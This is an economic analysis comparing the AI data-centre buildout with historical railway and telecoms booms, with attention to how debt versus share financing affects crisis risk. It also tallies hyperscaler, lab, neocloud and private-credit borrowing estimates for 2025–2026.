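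A country enters what they call the business "red zone" when, over the past three years, business debt has risen by more than about nine percentage points as a share of annual output and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. The debt increase puts the country in the top fifth of all cases, and the share price increase puts it in the top third. They define a household red zone in the same way, using household debt and house prices.

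The table gives the share of cases in which a financial crisis began within the next three years.

| Growth in share prices | Middling growth in business debt | Very fast growth in business debt |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4% | 19% |
| Middling | 8% | 19% |
| Fast | 11% | 45% |

A country in the business red zone had a crisis 45% of the time, compared with 11% when share prices had risen just as fast but business debt had grown at a middling pace. This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about AI, and it supports that claim. The household red zone led to a crisis 37% of the time, so by this measure business booms were at least as dangerous as housing booms. Red zones also predicted years in which output shrank by 2% or more, and financial crises explained only part of this link.

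The threshold for business debt is high, however. American output is around $30 trillion a year, so a rise of nine percentage points in three years would mean roughly $2.7 trillion of debt beyond what keeps pace with the economy. Damodaran put the big technology companies' borrowing at $160 billion in 2025, and three years at that rate would be less than a fifth of the $2.7 trillion. AI borrowing has grown a great deal since, but it would have to reach about $900 billion a year to push the country into the red zone without a wider boom in business debt.

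The risk of a crisis also depends on how many countries are booming together. A country's own business red zone raises the chance of a crisis by about 34 percentage points, but by only about 18 once the estimates account for the share of countries in the zone. Much of the remaining danger comes from being part of a worldwide boom. On these estimates, Israel in 2001, the only country then in the business red zone, faced a risk about 22 points above normal, while Denmark in 2007, when a third of the countries were in it, faced a risk 56 points above normal. If the AI boom stays mostly American, Israel's figure may be the better guide, although a crash in the United States would spread further than one in Israel.

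Business red zones have come in three waves since 1980: the mid to late 1980s, 1997–99 and 2004–07. The late-1990s wave looks most like the AI boom, since it included the dot-com boom. The authors acknowledge that the link between business red zones and later crises weakened somewhat when they added those years, because the new cases were false alarms.

### When bondholders take the loss

*Macroeconomic effects of corporate default crisis* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2014) uses data on American corporate bond defaults from 1866 to 2010 to compare bond-market crises with banking crises. It finds that the bond-market crises had far smaller effects on the wider economy, even though between 20% and 50% of all corporate bonds were in default in some of them, and companies at times owed nearly as much to bondholders as to banks.

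This fits the theory that the harm depends on how much the lenders themselves have borrowed, since bondholders usually have no depositors to repay. For AI, the result suggests that heavy losses on hyperscalers' bonds would hurt the economy less than equal losses at banks.

Private credit is harder to classify because some of its funds borrow from banks. Their losses could therefore reach the banks, whereas losses on nineteenth-century railway bonds often did not. The study also covers only one country, and nobody can cleanly separate the damage done by bond defaults from the damage done by bank failures in the same year.

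### Which businesses did the borrowing

Economists have paid most attention to household debt since the crisis of 2007–08, as Laeven, Ivashina and colleagues (2025) point out in conference slides, but their own work argues for looking at companies again. *Corporate Debt, Boom-Bust Cycles, and Financial Crises* (Ivashina, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2024) uses data on lending to different industries in 115 economies between 1940 and 2014. It finds that companies account for two-thirds of the growth in credit before financial crises and three-quarters of the bad loans afterwards. Growth in company debt predicts crises about as well as growth in household debt.

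If companies take most new credit in ordinary times too, their two-thirds share before a crisis does not help identify a dangerous boom. The figure for bad loans is more useful for understanding how a crisis unfolds, because bad loans weaken banks. It suggests that even a crisis people remember for its mortgages can do much of its damage to banks through loans to companies.

In another version of the paper, Ivashina and colleagues find that company borrowing is more closely linked to later crises when lenders have secured it on assets whose value rises and falls with the boom. They also find that crises are more likely when credit grows very unevenly across companies, and that recoveries are slower when a crisis follows a company debt boom. AI loans fit the first two descriptions well, because lenders often secure them on chips and data centres that would lose value in a correction, and the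 money goes to a small group of firms. The data end long before anyone borrowed against AI chips, so this comparison is only an analogy.

Karsten Müller, one of the same team, and Emil Verner reached a related conclusion in *Credit Allocation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, which also sorted lending by industry, in more than a hundred countries since 1940. Credit to businesses that sell mainly at home, such as construction and property firms, tended to come before slow growth and financial crises, while credit to industries that compete abroad, such as manufacturing, tended to be followed by lasting growth without a higher risk of a crisis. Müller and Verner point out that home-market firms are usually smaller, borrow more against property and default more often in a crisis.

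AI borrowers fall on both sides of that line. A cloud company sells computing to customers around the world, much as a manufacturer sells goods. A data-centre developer is a property company that borrows against a building and depends on local rents. If the pattern carries over, loans to developers and neoclouds should worry people more than bonds from the largest technology companies.

### Why the studies disagree

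*Zombies at Large?* finds that business debt booms don't make recessions worse, while *Predictable Financial Crises* finds that they often lead to a crisis. The findings differ partly because Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues study recessions that have already begun and measure how bad they were, while Greenwood and colleagues study every year in the record and check whether a crisis followed. A debt boom could make a crisis more likely without making the typical recession deeper.

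That can't be the whole answer, because recessions with a financial crisis are usually worse. If business debt booms caused many more financial crises, the average recession after such a boom should look worse too, and it doesn't.

The studies' treatment of share prices explains more of the gap. *Zombies at Large?* considers growth in business debt without accounting for whether share prices were also booming. When Greenwood and colleagues do the same, they also find a weak link. A one-standard-deviation rise in business debt raises the chance of a crisis within three years by 3.4 percentage points, against 9.2 for household debt. The danger appears when fast borrowing and soaring share prices coincide, as they do in only about 6% of the cases in their data. Booms that rare would barely affect an average over all business cycles.

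Some of the disagreement depends on which countries are studied. Most of the 115 economies in Ivashina's data are not rich, and companies there rely heavily on banks, so her results may apply less to the United States. But the choice of countries does not explain away the red-zone result, because the business red zone raised the chance of a crisis by 33 percentage points in developed countries and 39 in developing ones.

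The type of lender probably matters too. Giesecke and colleagues found that bond defaults did little damage to the wider economy, while the studies that link company debt to crises mostly define a crisis as trouble at banks. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, the main definition requires either a bank panic, or a fall of more than 30% in bank shares together with widespread bank failures. Investment funds could therefore lose hundreds of billions of dollars on AI loans, and the losses could slow the economy, without meeting that definition, as long as the banks held up.

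How economists date crises matters less. The main list in that study has a crisis starting in 4.0% of country-years, while the list behind *Leveraged Bubbles* has 2.6% for the countries and years it covers. One list counts the 2008 global crisis and the 2010–11 eurozone crisis separately, and the other counts them as one. The red-zone results were much the same with either list.

The role of company debt is still disputed. Chun-Che Chi (2025) discussed the paper by Ivashina and her co-authors at a conference and contrasted it with earlier studies that found company debt played a limited role in the Great Recession. He said its data on firms' debts were unusually comprehensive.

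### Few episodes, and no experiment

Even 140 years of history contains few comparable cases. *Leveraged Bubbles* has 34 recessions that followed a housing bubble, and fewer after it excludes the years around the world wars and splits the rest by how fast lending grew. The business red zone covers about 75 country-years, but many are consecutive years of a single boom. Sweden's boom counts three times, for 1987, 1988 and 1989, and neighbouring countries often boomed together. Greenwood and colleagues correct for this. In one of their estimates, the correction cuts the t-statistic, a measure of how clearly a result stands out from chance, from 5.6 to 3.1, so the result still holds but much less clearly.

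Booms are not randomly assigned to debt or share financing, so all these studies compare booms that also differ in other ways. Lenders are most generous when everyone is confident, and that confidence may also lead firms to build far too much. Debt would then appear to cause damage that the overbuilding would have done anyway. The bias could also run the other way. Lenders prefer borrowers with steady income and saleable assets, so the riskiest ventures tend to rely on shareholders, which would make debt look safer than it is.

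It is also unclear whether bubbles cause recessions. Jordà and colleagues avoid claiming that they do, because share prices may fall when investors see a recession coming for some other reason. If central banks cut interest rates quickly after the dot-com crash because commercial banks were healthy and inflation was low, the mildness of the recession that followed reflects the policy as well as the financing.

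The data also end too early to capture recent growth in private credit, with bond defaults covered to 2010, bubbles to 2013 and business debt to 2019. None of these studies includes a correction in an industry that had borrowed heavily from private credit funds against equipment that wears out within a few years.

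## What happened when railways and telephone networks were overbuilt?

British railways in the 1840s, American railways after the Civil War and telecoms networks in the late 1990s are the usual precedents for the AI buildout. Each time, investors paid for a costly physical network before anyone knew how much traffic it would carry. The telecoms boom allows the closest comparison between debt and share financing, because the same enthusiasm about the internet also produced a boom in start-ups, and both booms turned down in 2000. Shareholders funded most of the start-ups, while the carriers, the companies that owned the telephone and data lines, borrowed heavily.

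### Internet start-ups and telecoms carriers

According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), the telecoms boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The forecasts turned out badly wrong. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States grew about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about a hundred times as much. Capacity therefore grew roughly 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Internet start-ups, which built websites, software and brands, put perhaps $10–20 billion into lasting assets, compared with about $150 billion for the carriers.

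The start-ups sold shares, first to venture capitalists and then to the public, and had little that a lender could seize. The carriers could borrow against their networks and paying customers. Worldwide, the telecoms industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, according to Noam (2006). Amazon, however, also borrowed. It raised €690 million from bonds in February 2000, weeks before technology shares peaked, and that cash helped it survive the crash.

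When the public stopped buying their shares, most start-ups spent their remaining cash and closed. Their shareholders lost nearly everything they had invested, and few of the start-ups had large debts to default on.

The carriers still owed interest while the price of network capacity collapsed. Prices for capacity between big cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70% a year for three years, according to findings from the research firm TeleGeography reported in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). A fast line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002.

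*Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that a record $96.9 billion of high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, defaulted in 2002. That was 12.8% of the market, and followed $63.6 billion of defaults in 2001. Telecoms and other communications companies accounted for more than half of the total in both years. In Europe's much smaller market, about 40% of high-yield bonds defaulted in 2002, and nearly all of the defaulted debt was issued by telecoms companies.

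Lenders also got very little back. Altman and Bana measure recovery by the price of a bond just after default. Telecoms bonds fetched about 16 cents on the dollar in 2001 and 2002, compared with 25 cents for all the bonds that defaulted in 2002 and a long-run median of 39. Altman and Bana mainly blame a shortage of buyers, because far more defaulted bonds came up for sale than specialist funds could absorb. This is the fire-sale argument applied to bonds. In their data, the default rate alone accounts for more than half of the variation in yearly recovery rates. A shortage of buyers can't explain all of that link, because a bad year for business both raises defaults and lowers what the assets can earn.

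WorldCom, a long-distance carrier, was the largest failure. Its bonds fell from investment grade to junk in May 2002, and in July it defaulted on more than $23 billion of them, then the biggest default in history, Investment Executive reported. WorldCom had faked its earnings, but Altman and Bana argue that it had looked weaker than investment grade long before the downgrade. They think it went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. Bondholders recovered 12 to 14 cents on the dollar. Of all the bond issues that defaulted in 2002, 39% had been investment grade when sold, up from 14% the year before.

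A fall in business spending on technology explains more of the American recession of 2001, which lasted only eight months, than telecoms debt does. Real investment in computers, software and communications equipment grew by 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001. The timing of defaults also counts against telecoms debt as the cause. They started climbing in 1999 but peaked in the third quarter of 2002, after the recession had ended. Altman and Bana describe the bond market's decline as "orderly with little panic", and high-yield bonds as a whole lost only about 1.5% in 2002, including interest.

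The telecoms industry itself suffered much more. Noam describes how capital spending fell by half, equipment makers collapsed and research withered, with no recovery until 2004. In *The Great Telecom Implosion*, Starr (2002) counted half a million lost jobs and about $2 trillion of lost share value. Telecoms debt also hurt shareholders elsewhere. When WorldCom corrected its accounts, investors everywhere became warier of shares, which helped extend the global slump in share prices into a third year, according to the BIS's *73rd Annual Report*.

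The comparison between start-ups and carriers supports the claim about debt within the industry but not for the economy as a whole. Even within the industry, it doesn't isolate the effect of debt. The carriers spent perhaps ten times as much on lasting assets as the start-ups, so a halt in their spending would have cost more jobs even if shareholders had paid for everything. The episode does show that an industry can default on a record amount of debt without a banking crisis, which agrees with Giesecke and colleagues' finding that losses on bonds do less harm than losses at banks.

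Most of the bankrupt carriers kept operating. According to om.co's *The bankrupt go bankrupt*, there were 47 telecoms bankruptcies between January 2001 and October 2002, and most of these companies were due to emerge almost free of debt. The long-haul carrier Viatel immediately resumed competing on price when it came out of bankruptcy, which helped customers but hurt carriers that were still paying their lenders.

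WorldCom emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, and Verizon bought it two years later. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and sold a 61.5% stake to a Singaporean state-backed company for $250 million. The satellite-phone company Iridium, whose system had cost about $5 billion, sold for $25 million.

Much of the fibre stayed dark, or unused, for years. In June 2001, 95% of it was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The carriers replied that only lit fibre counts as supply. They had a point, since digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to bury spare strands at the same time. A few years later, an analyst told Wired that only about 11% of the fibre linking major American and European cities was lit. But the fibre remained useful. In 2005 Google advertised for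 staff to negotiate contracts for dark fibre, and streaming video later filled lines that the original investors had paid for.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's railways grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to nearly 6,900 in 1851. At the peak in 1847, railway construction took 6.7% of the country's output. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has documented that almost all the money came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. On the face of it, shares financed the boom.

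But investors put down only a small deposit on the shares and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, collected daily prices for these partly paid shares. At the end of 1845 the 186 newly listed railways had issued shares with a face value of £158.0 million, on which investors had paid £15.6 million. They still owed about £142 million, between a quarter and a third of Britain's annual output at the time.

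Suppose an investor paid £2 towards a £20 share and owed the other £18. If the market then valued the finished railway at £22 a share, the partly paid share would rise to £4, so a 10% gain in the railway's value would double the investor's money. If the market valued the railway at £18 a share, the partly paid share would be worthless and the investor would still owe £18. Someone who bought a fully paid share with £2 of their own money and an £18 loan would be in much the same position. Campbell found that first-day gains on new railway shares averaged 107% in 1845, and estimates that they would have been between 3% and 7% if investors had paid in full.

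Then the companies began to call on shareholders for the rest of the money due on their shares. Campbell studied 971 of these calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of its call. About half of that fall had reversed when measured over five weeks, which suggests that people were selling because they needed cash. *The Economist* wrote in 1848 of "constantly an increasing number of sellers, and a constantly diminishing number of buyers".

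The promise to pay calls was less binding than a bank loan. If a shareholder missed a call, the company could sue or take the share back. Investors missed calls more often when the share was worth less than the payment, so some of them evidently treated the promise as optional.

The railways cost more to build and earned less than promoters had promised. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), promoters promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. Construction cost 50% to 100% more than that, and the new lines earned between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5% to 5% of construction costs instead of the promised 10%, before paying for coal and staff. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

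A parliamentary committee listed the scale of railway investment among the causes of the commercial crisis of 1847, along with pressures such as the cost of importing food after bad harvests. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would abandon much of their planned construction. Krugman attributes a "nasty recession" to the fall in capital spending. Shareholders mostly kept their railways because there were few lenders to seize them, and the main lines kept paying dividends, though at a lower rate. Stronger companies gradually absorbed the weaker ones.

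Britain had railway manias in the 1830s and 1860s as well as the 1840s. Investors did well out of the 1830s mania, which ended without a crisis. The 1860s mania relied on opaque new financial techniques and led to the failure of the finance house Overend, Gurney in 1866 and a banking panic (Odlyzko 2024, *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*). It fits the claim about debt well, but the contrast between the 1830s and the 1840s does not, because railways sold shares by instalment in both decades. One early line, the Cheltenham and Great Western, took back nearly a quarter of its shares from investors who hadn't paid their instalments. The 1830s mania ended better mainly because its railways ran between places with plenty of traffic.

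### American railways in 1873 and 1893

American railways relied much more on bonds, and promoters sold many of them in Europe as the network doubled from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873. The promoters often gave bond buyers free shares, so some railways had almost no shareholders' money to absorb a loss.

In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company was selling bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railway being built through thinly settled country to the Pacific coast. When sales slowed, the bank lent the railway money itself, much of it from deposits. The bank closed on 18 September. Depositors at other banks rushed to withdraw their savings, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Dozens of railways defaulted over the next few years. The contraction lasted 65 months according to the official chronology of American recessions, the longest on record, although economic historians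 dispute how much of it was falling output and how much was falling prices.

The Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed in February 1893, and bank runs followed in the spring and summer. About 500 banks closed, at least temporarily, and by the middle of the decade railways with roughly a quarter of the country's track were bankrupt. Unemployment stayed above 10% for about five years. Railway debt was only one cause. Investors also feared that the United States would abandon the gold standard, and farmers were struggling with low crop prices.

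Both slumps were far worse than the one in 2001, even though bondholders took heavy losses in all three. The obvious difference is the banking system. Cooke's bank had mixed a railway's finances with its depositors' savings, and the United States had no central bank to lend to sound banks during a run and no national deposit insurance. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly, and bank customers had no reason to panic. The American railways therefore show what can happen when losses on an overbuilt network reach weak banks, but they provide less evidence about the effect of bonds alone.

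Trains kept running through most of these bankruptcies because of a procedure called receivership. A court appointed a receiver to manage the railway, stopped interest payments and let the receiver borrow money that would be repaid before the old bonds. This avoided debt overhang, so repairs could go ahead.

Bankers such as J. P. Morgan then reorganised the railways' debts and shares. Bondholders swapped their bonds for new ones with lower interest, plus preferred shares, whose dividends the railway could skip in a bad year. The old shareholders usually had to put in more cash to keep a stake, and trustees chosen by the bankers often controlled the board for several years. The reorganised railways had less interest to pay each year, and a few large groups soon controlled most of the track.

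### How big the AI buildout is by comparison

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, compares average yearly investment in five American infrastructure booms.

| Boom | Period | Average investment a year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
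| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The first four figures are actual spending, while the AI figure is a projection based on what developers have announced. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of a 200-megawatt data-centre campus, about $8.2 billion, and scales it up to the 200 gigawatts that American data centres might add. He then spreads the resulting $8.2 trillion over eight years, allowing for economic growth. He describes 200 gigawatts as the most that current plans could produce, and warns that shortages of power and chips could prevent much of it. If developers built half, the AI figure would be 1.4%, below the figure for the highways.

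Averages over several years also hide the peaks that do the damage. Britain's 6.7% in 1847 lasted a single year, and Krugman blames the sharp drop afterwards for the recession. An AI boom that averaged 2.8% over eight years could be well above that in the year before a correction.

The telecoms boom was the smallest of the five as a share of GDP, but it still produced record defaults. Lenders' losses depend on how much the builders borrowed and how far the price of their product falls, and a boom's share of GDP is a poor guide to either. That share better indicates how much spending would disappear if construction stopped.

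### Was the money wasted?

Some economists think that bubbles like these do good in the end. Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that each technological revolution begins with a financial frenzy, which pays for far more infrastructure than cautious investors would fund. A crash follows, and then a long period in which the rest of the economy puts the cheap infrastructure to use. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, makes a similar argument in an essay reposted in EnglundMacro's *Ai, Britain’s 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* (2025). He points out that railways, electrification and the internet all needed huge investment before anyone had found uses that would pay for it. His idea of a productive bubble also depends on financing, because he considers speculation in the stock market much less dangerous than speculation that runs through the banks.

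Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, were less positive than the usual story, in which investors lost their money but Britain got its railways, when Harford (2025) put it to them in *Are bubbles good, actually?*. Odlyzko accepts that the 1840s left Britain with a very useful national network. But it could have been laid out more efficiently, and families who had invested their savings paid for the mistakes. The fair comparison is with the railways that Britain would have built more slowly without a mania, and nobody can know what those would have looked like.

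Still, the track and fibre outlasted the companies that laid them, and this part of the argument applies least well to AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion goes on the building and about $0.4 billion on power connections. The other $5.6 billion, about two-thirds, goes on chips and other computing equipment, which lose their value within years. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of his talk, puts the computing share of the whole buildout lower, at half, with a third for buildings and the rest for new power capacity.

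If a third of the spending goes on things that last, the durable part of the AI buildout would come to about 0.9% of GDP a year, close to the whole of the telecoms boom and well below the railways. If half does, it would be 1.4%. Both figures generously assume that the buildings will suit whatever comes next. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that newer chips need more power and cooling, and that older data centres may be expensive to convert. The power connections may be the most valuable part for a later owner, since getting one can take several years.

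Telecoms networks also had short-lived parts. Fibre needs electronics at each end, and these went out of date quickly but were cheap enough for a new owner to replace. In an AI data centre, the short-lived chips make up most of the cost. A buyer who bought an old campus at a tenth of its original price would still have to spend billions on new chips.

If a correction cut the cost of renting AI chips as steeply as the cost of a line from New York to Los Angeles fell after 2000, researchers and small companies could afford work that is now too expensive for them. They would have to do it soon, because chips left idle for four years would not hold up as well as the fibre that went unused from 2001 to 2005, which was still almost as good as new when it was needed.

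## How is the AI buildout being paid for?

Hyperscalers spend far more on the AI buildout than AI labs, neoclouds or data-centre developers. They paid for it mostly out of profits until 2024, but now issue bonds at roughly ten times their earlier pace. AI labs get most of their outside money by selling shares, while neoclouds and data-centre developers borrow most of theirs. Many of these firms are one another's customers. The telecoms boom also had both kinds of financing, with start-ups selling shares and carriers borrowing.

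### Hyperscalers

*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long carried less debt relative to their assets than other American firms. The table shows how these five companies' spending and borrowing have grown since.

| Period | Capital spending | Bonds sold | Bonds sold per $100 of capital spending |
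|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–24, yearly average | Mostly from cash flow | $28 billion | n/a |
| 2025 | $380 billion | $120 billion | $32 |
| 2026, expected | About $760 billion | $228–296 billion | $30–39 |

The figures for capital spending and for bonds up to 2025 come from Chicago Booth, which expects spending to roughly double this year. The range for 2026 bonds is a market estimate reported in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Morningstar reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler.

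The hyperscalers' bond sales jumped relative to their spending in 2025. Bond sales have more than doubled again in 2026, but so has spending, and bond sales still equal only about a third of it. So the companies' borrowing has grown much faster over the past year than their dependence on it.

The ratio is rough, because spending on chips can't be traced to a particular source of money. A company might pay for chips with cash and sell bonds to buy back its own shares or replace old bonds that have fallen due. But Chicago Booth expects capital spending to soon overtake the cash the five companies earn from their operations. A company then has to run down its savings or find outside money, even if it pays its shareholders nothing. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also dates the change to this year. It thinks strong cash flow limited hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026, according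 to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of its November report.

### AI labs

AI labs have no large older business to draw on, so they depend on investors. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The sale raised about $81 billion, about two-thirds of what the five hyperscalers together raised from bonds in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, so it had sold only about 5% of the company.

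Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune. People who bought in the offering and sold at the low lost money, but Anthropic owed them nothing.

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that share sales could pay for much of the buildout. They argued that AI valuations were volatile, that companies could sell shares only during short periods, and that selling shares to build long-lived assets was expensive for existing owners. Anthropic's offering shows that at least one well-known lab can raise very large sums this way. It is weak evidence that a data-centre developer could do the same, because a developer's shares offer steady rent and little hope of spectacular growth.

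Some of the companies that supply AI developers also invest in them. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it (Cape Fear Advisors, *How to Read an AI Headline*, 2026).

Labs use borrowed money too, but other companies usually do the borrowing. Hyperscalers and developers borrow to build the capacity that labs rent, and the $35 billion vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone set up in June keeps its debt off Anthropic's books. Adding that $35 billion to the $81 billion from the share sale makes debt about 30% of the total.

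That sum leaves out what a lab has promised to pay for computing. Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. A lab that has never borrowed but owes $20 billion a year under such contracts can run out of money as quickly as one with large bonds to repay. Similarly, British investors in 1845 could hold railway shares without a loan and still owe nine-tenths of the price. These contracts may be easier to renegotiate than bonds, though, since a supplier would often rather change the terms than lose a big customer.

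### Neoclouds and developers

Neoclouds have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, by Chicago Booth's count. That is small compared with the hyperscalers' bonds, and a single deal for Anthropic in June raised as much. But if AI disappoints, a neocloud has little besides the rent on its chips to pay its interest, whereas Alphabet can use its advertising revenue.

Data-centre developers borrow more heavily. Chicago Booth puts borrowing for particular data centres at about $250 billion. This debt is usually repaid from the rents of named tenants and falls due much sooner than hyperscalers' bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks lenders typically supply 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. Hyperscalers put much of their own money into the computing equipment inside, so debt can be a modest share of a campus's total cost even when the company that owns the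 building is heavily indebted.

Much of this lending comes from private credit funds, which are hard to measure. Chicago Booth's figure of about $200 billion is Hepp's own estimate. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate slightly more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit loans, up from less than 1% about a decade earlier. The two estimates are similar partly by coincidence. Hepp was trying to measure lending for infrastructure, while Aldasoro and colleagues used a commercial database's categories for AI, big data and cloud technology, which include software firms that may never build a data centre.

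In the same database, the average loan to an AI company was for $169 million, nearly twice the size of other loans. It lasted 4.7 years and had an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 6.1 points for borrowers in other industries. Aldasoro and colleagues suspect that either lenders or shareholders are wrong, because these interest rates are ordinary while AI share prices imply extraordinary growth. Both could be right if AI companies have a small chance of enormous success and an ordinary chance of failure, because a lender gains nothing from the success. But most of the loans are new, so few have been through a bad year.

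### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI borrowing in 2026 range from about $230 billion to more than $800 billion, and figures for wider obligations reach $4 trillion. They differ mostly because they count different kinds of obligations from different parties.

| Figure | Who counts | Whose obligations | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $305 billion, all of 2026 | Bank of England | Six hyperscalers | New bonds |
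| More than $680 billion, by October 2026 | Federal Reserve | All borrowers for advanced computing | New public bonds and some privately sold securities |
| More than $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve | All borrowers for advanced computing | Public debt still to be repaid |
| About $1.07 trillion | Hepp | Hyperscalers, developers, neoclouds and others | Bonds, project loans, private credit and other funded debt |
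| More than $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | Seven large technology firms | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees, but no debt |
| Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Six hyperscalers | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

The first two rows differ mainly because the Fed also counts chipmakers, developers and companies with weak credit ratings. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed's $680 billion is about five times the amount for the whole of 2023. That figure is still incomplete because, according to EconoTimes, the Fed counts securities that big institutions can resell to one another but leaves out loans and notes placed directly with a few lenders. The market estimate of $599 billion for the year uses other definitions, so the $81 billion gap does not correspond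 to any particular group of deals.

Two Fed officials have used the figure of $800 billion for different measures of debt. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said AI-linked firms would borrow at least that much during 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the outstanding debt of seven firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year, including bonds they sold long before the boom.

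Estimates of AI's share of the bond market look even harder to reconcile. The Bank of England says hyperscalers account for about 8% of investment-grade bond sales and the IMF says about 10%, but the Fed puts advanced computing at about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) makes clear that the Bank's figure is a share of worldwide sales. If $305 billion is 8% of that market, the market is worth about $3.8 trillion a year. The Fed leaves out bonds from banks and other financial companies. Even if its whole $680 billion had been investment grade, 31% would imply a market of only $2.2 trillion. The Fed therefore counts a bigger group of borrowers in a smaller market. Its figure better shows how far AI dominates lending to nonfinancial companies, while the Bank's better shows how much of the world's bond money goes to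 a few companies.

#### Leases

A company records a lease as a liability only when it gets the use of the building. If Microsoft signs a lease today for a data centre that opens in 2028, the commitment is binding but does not yet appear among its debts. The rating agency Moody's has counted about $970 billion of hyperscalers' lease commitments, of which about $660 billion is off their balance sheets. S&P Global Ratings found a similar figure, about $675 billion, for leases that hyperscalers had signed but not started, according to Chicago Booth.

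The Fed's equivalent figure is more than $1 trillion up to mid-2026 for seven firms, including Broadcom and Nvidia. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's numbers from company filings and found $1.14 trillion, including $329 billion at Microsoft.

Adding the developers' $250 billion of project debt to the $1 trillion of lease commitments would count many of the same buildings twice, because the rent from those leases repays the developers' loans.

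#### What the $3 trillion and $4 trillion mean

Barr described the Fed's $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". Cape Fear Advisors puts the total at $3.18 trillion, made up of the $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies.

"Nominal" means that the Fed adds up future payments at face value. If a hyperscaler agrees to pay $100 million a year for 15 years, the Fed counts $1.5 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth only about $1.04 billion today. Companies record a bond as debt without its future interest, so a dollar in the Fed's total is a smaller burden than a dollar of recorded debt.

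The total also includes payments that may never come due, and some that have little to do with data centres. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase commitments covers energy and content as well as supplies. For Meta's Louisiana campus, the total includes both the rent and a guarantee of the buildings' final value. Nvidia's $279 billion is mostly commitments to its own suppliers, so if a hyperscaler has ordered the finished chips, the total includes both the chips and their parts.

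In other ways the $3 trillion is too low a measure of what the industry has promised. It leaves out whatever AI labs, developers and neoclouds owe unless one of the seven firms has also promised to pay. The rebuilt total also ends before August 2026, when Nvidia signed its biggest guarantee, of up to $105 billion. Including that guarantee raises the share of guarantees in the total from about 4% to about 7%.

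The Bank of England's $4 trillion is a similar sum for a different set of companies, with their existing debt added. Adding Barr's $800 billion of debt to the Fed's $3 trillion gives nearly the same number, but this is partly a coincidence, because the Bank includes SpaceX and leaves out Broadcom and Nvidia. Faisal stresses that the $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses. The hyperscalers would lose that much only if they paid every lease, contract and guarantee in full and got nothing useful in return. The figure is better read as a measure of how much of their future income they have already committed.

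### Circular financing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The circular part is suppliers funding their own customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

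More than two-thirds of the money in these deals is therefore debt. The companies that received the $950 billion have also agreed to buy more than it can cover, and would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

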